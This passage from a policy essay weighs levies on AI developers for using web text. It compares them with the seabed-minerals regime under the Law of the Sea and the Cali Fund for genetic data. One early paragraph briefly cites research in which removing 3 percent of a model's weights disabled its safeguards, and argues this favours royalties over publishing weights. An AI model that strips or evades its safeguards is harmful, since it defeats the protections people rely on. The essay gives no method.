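Open weights also benefit the wrong people, or at least only some of the right ones. Start-ups and universities gain directly because they have engineers and computers. A forum volunteer gains if competition makes chatbots cheaper. A reporter who has lost her job gets nothing she can live on. Garrido-Merchán draws on Ostrom's work for the principle that a commons is unstable if members can take from it without contributing what it needs. Wikipedia needs editors, donations and server capacity, which open weights don't supply.

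Publishing a model's weights leaves authors who wanted to refuse the use of their work worse off. A company that keeps its weights private can retrain the model or filter its answers if it finds that the model has memorised, say, a man's account of his addiction. Once the weights are public, nobody can do that for every copy, and nobody can ensure that the safeguards stay in place. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3 percent of a model's weights disabled its safeguards. For the most capable systems, this is a good reason to prefer a royalty to publication.

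Keller's levy would exempt free open models, so developers could choose between publishing a model and paying. The exemption would have to apply to each model separately, or a company could publish last year's model and keep selling this year's without owing anything.

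## Whether shared heritage can be administered: seabed minerals and genetic data

If developers may keep their models as long as they pay, someone has to set the price, collect the money and decide who gets it. Governments have tried to build systems to do this for deep-seabed minerals and for genetic data in open databases. The seabed system has existed on paper since 1982 and has never paid out a royalty. The fund for genetic data opened in February 2025 and had raised $7,085 by October 2026.

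### Pardo's proposal

In a speech to a General Assembly committee in November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked governments to declare the ocean floor the "common heritage of mankind" and set up an agency to manage it. Potato-sized nodules rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie across large parts of the ocean floor. Pardo feared that the few countries with the technology to reach the deep seabed would divide it among themselves, much as European governments had divided other continents. He thought the agency could be taking in $6 billion a year by 1975, most of it for poor countries.

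Pardo assumed that the shared area would begin about twelve miles from shore, or where the water became deeper than 200 metres. Over the next fifteen years coastal governments won control of resources out to 200 nautical miles, which gave them most of the known offshore oil. Individual countries had therefore gained a large part of the heritage before any agency existed to manage the rest.

In 1970 the General Assembly adopted Pardo's principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Its declaration stated that nobody could appropriate the seabed beyond national limits, and that mining there should benefit mankind as a whole, especially poor countries. The declaration was not binding, but governments later wrote binding rules in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they finished in 1982 and which took effect in 1994.

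### From the seabed to the ship

Under Part XI, no government, company or person may own any of the international seabed, and all rights in its minerals belong to mankind. The International Seabed Authority, whose members are all the countries that have joined the Convention, acts on mankind's behalf.

A company that wants to mine the seabed needs a member government to sponsor it and take responsibility for making it follow the rules. In 2011 the Convention's Seabed Disputes Chamber advised that poor countries must meet the same standards as rich ones as sponsors, since companies would otherwise look for the most lenient sponsor.

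The company must then survey an area large enough for two mine sites, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its data. The Authority picks one part and reserves it for poor countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. The applicant doesn't know which part it will lose, so it has good reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority also gets an expensive survey for free.

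The company receives a contract for the other part. It never owns the site, but it owns the minerals once it has brought them up. It pays the Authority for them. Under the 1982 text, a miner could choose to pay 5 percent of the metals' market value for ten years and 12 percent after that, or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. The Authority is supposed to share the money fairly among countries, with special regard for the poorest.

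### What the 1994 agreement removed

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention in 1982, mainly because of Part XI. By the early 1990s almost all the countries that had ratified it were developing ones, which had neither the money nor the technology to make the system work. Governments therefore negotiated a second agreement, in 1994, which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. It removed:

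- the duty of miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise and to poor countries
- the limit on seabed production, which would have protected countries that mine the same metals on land
- the duty of member governments to finance the Enterprise's first mine
- the fixed charges, which gave way to a rule that payments should be similar to those for mining on land
- the power of a later conference to change the system by a three-quarters vote and bind countries that disagreed

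The agreement also let groups of countries with a particular interest, such as the largest consumers of the metals, block decisions in the Authority's Council. It kept the ban on appropriation, the reserved sites and the principle of sharing.

Most industrial countries then joined. The United States obtained most of the changes it had asked for, and the Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the country remains outside the Convention because the Senate has never approved it. Countries with money and technology had negotiated the removal of the provisions that would have burdened them immediately, leaving a promise to share revenue if mining ever became profitable. Governments that tried to negotiate a similar treaty on AI training would probably face the same kind of bargaining, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

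### Sixty years without a royalty

Seabed mining is still at the exploration stage, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Deep-Sea Mining Governance and the Role of Geneva*. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors. Most of the interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of seabed between Hawaii and Mexico.

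No company can start commercial mining under the Authority until the Authority's members agree on a mining code. The headline of PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) suggests that they failed again to finish it when they met in July 2026. No contractor has sold any ore, so there are no royalties to share. So far, the main benefit to poor countries has been the training that contractors must give some of those countries' scientists.

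The delay is partly deliberate. More than 40 governments, including those of Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, want a moratorium until scientists know more about how mining would affect deep-sea life. The Authority is also supposed to protect the seabed, so waiting could be good management of a heritage. But it means nobody knows whether the Authority could divide money fairly.

The sums may be small even if mining succeeds. A mine that sold $1 billion worth of metal a year and paid a 5 percent royalty would bring in $50 million, or about $300,000 for each of the Authority's roughly 170 members. The Authority has therefore been considering a Common Heritage Fund, which would pool the money for shared purposes such as ocean research and training. Keller wants to fund institutions from an AI levy for a similar reason.

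### The American licences

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which told officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed. The permits rest on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 law under which the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. In Roman law terms, the American government regards the seabed as a res communis and each nodule, like a fish, as the property of whoever takes it. The Authority replies that the ban on appropriation binds every country, including those that never joined.

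When Congress passed the 1980 Act, it expected a treaty to follow. It put a small tax on seabed minerals and set up a trust fund that could have helped pay America's share under such a treaty. The tax lapsed ten years later without raising anything, and companies applying under the Act today do not owe it.

The leading applicant is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm applying through an American subsidiary. In September 2026 conservation groups sued the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, for certifying the company's exploration application. NOAA published none of the studies behind the application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's announcement of the suit, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by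 mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had cleared an early regulatory step in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

The first exploration leases the administration awarded, in November 2026, are a separate matter because they cover American federal waters, where the government already controls the minerals. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, which works out to about 19 cents an acre.

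The Metals Company also operates within the Authority's system through two contractors it owns, NORI and TOML, which Nauru and Tonga sponsor. Both explore sites that the Authority had reserved for developing countries, so part of the benefit meant for those countries now depends on a Canadian company that is also seeking a permit from Washington. NORI and TOML have taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The post describes the case as the first contentious one the Chamber has heard and the first judicial test of how much discretion the Authority has.

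The International Seabed Authority can't easily stop companies from mining outside its system. It can refuse or end contracts, and its members could refuse to buy the ore, but it has no ships and no power over a company that operates only under American law. A government that leaves the system, or never joins, can let its companies mine without sharing anything, while members' companies wait for the rules.

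### Ore and text

Some parts of the seabed system would transfer to web text quite easily. The ban on appropriation would make little difference to developers, since none of them claims to own the web. It would mostly affect platforms, which could not sell one developer the exclusive right to collect public posts. The rule that miners own what they bring up would let a developer keep its model.

The reserved site might work better for text than for ore. A miner gives up half of what it finds, whereas a developer could hand over a full copy of its cleaned training data and lose only its head start. The copy would be valuable to a university, because crawling and filtering are expensive. But a public body couldn't publish the data, because it would contain many protected works and some people's private histories. It would have to keep the data on its own computers and let researchers train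 models there.

State sponsorship would be hard to apply to web text. Deep-sea mining needs large, visible ships, and a company must carry out years of surveys before it can begin, whereas anyone with a server can scrape the web from any country. Pardo spoke before seabed mining had started, when governments could still decide who might take what. Most AI developers scraped the web before anybody proposed a system of permission, so for text governments can mostly decide only who pays afterwards.

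Royalties on ore are also simple to calculate, because ore can be weighed and its metals have a market price. A gigabyte of text has no market price, which is one difficulty with Vipra's data rent.

A deeper difference between seabed minerals and web text is that most web text already has an owner. Nobody made the nodules, and nobody lives 4,000 metres down. Some Pacific peoples regard the deep ocean as part of their heritage, but no one had a recognised property right there for Part XI to take away. A treaty that declared web text the common heritage of mankind would take the forum volunteer's copyright from her, much as colonial governments turned other people's land into Crown land. A system that only collected money would avoid this problem if it left her rights alone.

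The seabed also lies outside every country. No country could regulate it alone without claiming territory, so governments needed a treaty. Web text sits on servers in countries that already have copyright laws, tax offices and courts, so one government can start charging developers without waiting for the others. But developers can move their training to a country that doesn't charge.

Mining depletes seabed nodules, which grow by only a few millimetres in a million years. Two companies can't mine the same site, so someone has to decide which of them gets it. Web text doesn't need to be rationed this way, because many developers can train on the same article. That removes the usual reason for a gatekeeper and leaves only the question of how to share the gains. The seabed system's arrangements for sharing gains have never operated.

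### Genes in open databases

Genetic data resembles web text much more closely than seabed minerals do. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each country's authority over its plants, animals and microbes. A company that wanted a sample of a medicinal plant was supposed to ask the government's permission and agree to share what it earned. But researchers read the DNA of such samples and publish the sequences in open databases like GenBank, which the American government runs. Diplomats call these sequences "digital sequence information". A company can now download a gene's sequence and have a laboratory make the gene, without visiting the country or asking anyone.

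Copying a genetic sequence does not remove it from the database, and a public database may hold millions of sequences, each of which contributes little. When a researcher compares a gene with thousands of others before finding something useful, nobody can say which country's plant led to a drug. Negotiators could restrict access and trace every use, or keep the databases open and charge companies in some other way. Governments now have much the same choice with text.

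In 2024, member governments of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Cali, Colombia, and adopted *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a decision that set up the Cali Fund. Companies that benefit from sequence data, directly or indirectly, should pay the fund 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue, though these rates are only "indicative". A company doesn't have to show which sequences it used, and the payment doesn't depend on how many it downloaded.

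Only large companies are expected to pay into the fund. A company counts as large if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The listed industries include drugs, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology and services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence", so a company that sells a protein model trained on open sequences would already be in a listed industry. Companies in these industries that don't use sequence data aren't expected to pay, and neither are public databases and universities.

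A company that pays into the fund receives a certificate that it has met its obligation to share money for that year. At least half of the fund should go to needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify, where national law allows. The rest supports conservation and research in poorer countries.

The design resembles Keller's levy on AI companies, which would also charge for commercial success rather than access. The decision acknowledges that people disagree about who the resource belongs to, noting that in some world views genetic information "belongs to Mother Earth".

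### Why the fund is nearly empty

The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix of Britain had given $5,000, E-BIOM of Belgium $1,085 and TierraViva AI of Britain $1,000. Two other companies had promised another $3,571 between them.

The main problem is that payment is voluntary. The decision only invites governments to encourage companies to pay, and no country had passed or was debating a law to do so, according to an adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet. This creates a free-rider problem even for companies willing to pay. A drug company that pays 1 percent of its profits has less to spend than a rival that pays nothing, and both can download the same sequences. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris research institute, told reporters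 that companies may reasonably ask why they should contribute when competitors don't.

Some companies also want assurances about how the fund will spend their money, and some fear paying twice, because a government might not accept the fund's certificate. The drug industry's international federation objects that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found documents in which the federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The low receipts don't show whether opposition to the fund or uncertainty about its rules matters more, because companies that lobby against it and companies that wait for clearer rules both pay nothing.

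Governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major texts while the fund remained "nearly empty". The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the same indicative rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. It would let the fund pay out before then only if it reached $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the rate the fund grew in its first twenty months.

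An older treaty on crop seeds, in force since 2004, is stricter. In 2006 its members adopted standard terms on which breeders can take seeds from a shared international collection. A breeder who sells a new variety and prevents others from using it for research and breeding must pay about 0.8 percent of sales into a common fund. A breeder who leaves the variety open for such use is only encouraged to pay. An AI levy that exempted open models would work in nearly the same way.

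The crop fund hasn't earned much from breeders either. A new variety takes years to reach the market, and companies can often use seeds from their own collections instead. Governments have supplied most of the money. Norway's gives a sum equal to 0.1 percent of the country's seed sales each year. This suggests that even a compulsory charge fails if companies can avoid what triggers it. AI developers have fewer ways to avoid public text, but a charge on each use of a particular collection would push them towards other sources, including machine-generated text.

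### A levy on one quarter's revenue

The amount a company owes at the Cali rates depends heavily on whether the levy is on revenue or profit. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The company would owe $17 million for the quarter at 0.1 percent of revenue, but nothing at 1 percent of profit. It would still count as a large company, since its assets and sales are far above the fund's thresholds.

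The two rates produce the same payment only when profit is a tenth of revenue. A company with a lower margin pays less on the profit basis, and one with a higher margin pays less on the revenue basis. The clause that sets the rates does not specify who chooses between them. If companies choose, each will pay the smaller amount, and a fast-growing AI company that spends everything it earns on computers could pay nothing for years.

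Revenue is a better basis than profit for a levy that pays for a resource the company has already used, since a brewery has to pay for its barley even in a bad year. Profit is also much easier to move or postpone. There are still good arguments for charging profit. A levy on revenue falls on start-ups that are losing money, and it takes a larger share of profit from a company with a small margin than from one with a large margin. It could also be charged twice, if Anthropic paid on what it earns from a software company and the software company paid on what it earns from its customers.

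Even when applied to revenue, the Cali rate would raise little. Four quarters like this one would yield $68 million, so the company would take about 22 years to pay as much as it agreed to pay in the Bartz settlement. The 5 to 7 percent that Axel Voss suggested for Europe would raise between $850 million and $1.19 billion for the same quarter. At 0.1 percent, companies would need combined annual revenue of $1 trillion to raise the $1 billion a year hoped for from the Cali Fund.

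Neither rate measures what the resource contributed. Negotiators chose the Cali figures because companies might accept them, just as Paine chose his 10 percent. Governments set most tax rates the same way, so this isn't a fatal objection, but it means that the rate will depend mainly on who is negotiating.

### Who collects

The UN office that administers the Cali Fund cannot tax, so it depends on companies choosing to pay and governments choosing to press them. An AI levy would need a government to impose it. A country, or the European Union, could charge every company that sells AI services there, wherever the company trained its model. Competitors in that market would then all pay, and Landry's objection would be much weaker.

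Governments can still free-ride on one another. Each would like others to pay for Wikipedia and local journalism while its own companies pay nothing, and a government whose companies would pay most can threaten the rest. In June 2025 Canada withdrew a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The European Union has a bigger market than Canada and could resist for longer, but a small country that adopted an AI levy alone might have to give in.

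A newer treaty, on ocean life beyond national waters, took effect in January 2026. It requires rich member countries to pay into a fund for sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources, in proportion to what they already contribute to the treaty's budget. The fund can therefore receive money before anyone has agreed on how to charge companies. But the money comes from those countries' taxpayers, and a company that makes large profits from a deep-sea microbe pays no more than its ordinary taxes.

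Text has an advantage over genetic data in that copyright owners can sue an AI developer, whereas a drug company that ignores the Cali Fund faces no equivalent lawsuit. Governments could use that risk by protecting developers that pay the levy from certain claims, much as a Cali certificate is supposed to free a company from further demands. Developers might pay a good deal for such protection. But authors would lose the right to refuse, as they would under India's proposed licence. They would then have a strong case that the money belonged to them, which would leave less for everyone else.

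### Who receives

Dividing the money may be harder for text than for genes. The draft decision from Yerevan would give half of the Cali Fund's early payments to poorer countries. Of that half, 20 percent would be split equally, 10 percent would favour countries with lower incomes, and 70 percent would be allocated by an index of each country's biodiversity. The other half would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with a tenth of that half reserved for those in rich countries.

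The index works because the fund pays for conservation, so it can send money to where the species are. No comparable index exists for text. If governments divided an AI levy by the origin of the training data, most of it would go to rich, English-speaking countries, which have published the most text online. The Olmo 3 corpus was filtered to keep only English text, so a strict division by origin would give Tamil speakers almost nothing for a model that also serves them badly. If governments divided the levy by need, the money would reach poorer countries, but it would no longer pay people for what they had contributed. Supporters of shared heritage should find that easier to accept than authors would, since a share of an inheritance doesn't depend on the heir's own work.

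Under the Yerevan formula, $1.7 million of Anthropic's $17 million would be split equally among poorer countries, or about $11,000 each for 150 countries. The full $17 million could pay perhaps 200 reporters or Wikipedia engineers for a year, which is the practical case for funding a few institutions well.

Someone then has to choose the institutions. Governments do this in the Cali system, although the fund can also pay Indigenous institutions directly. Seven of the 26 experts who worked on the formula were to come from Indigenous peoples and local communities. The forum volunteers have no government or council that speaks for them, and the platform that hosts their answers would be the first to apply for the money. The community whose story an outsider posted might be better placed than the volunteers, because the Cali decision already treats such communities as groups that can receive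 money and say what they need. But a payment would not let the community have the story taken down.
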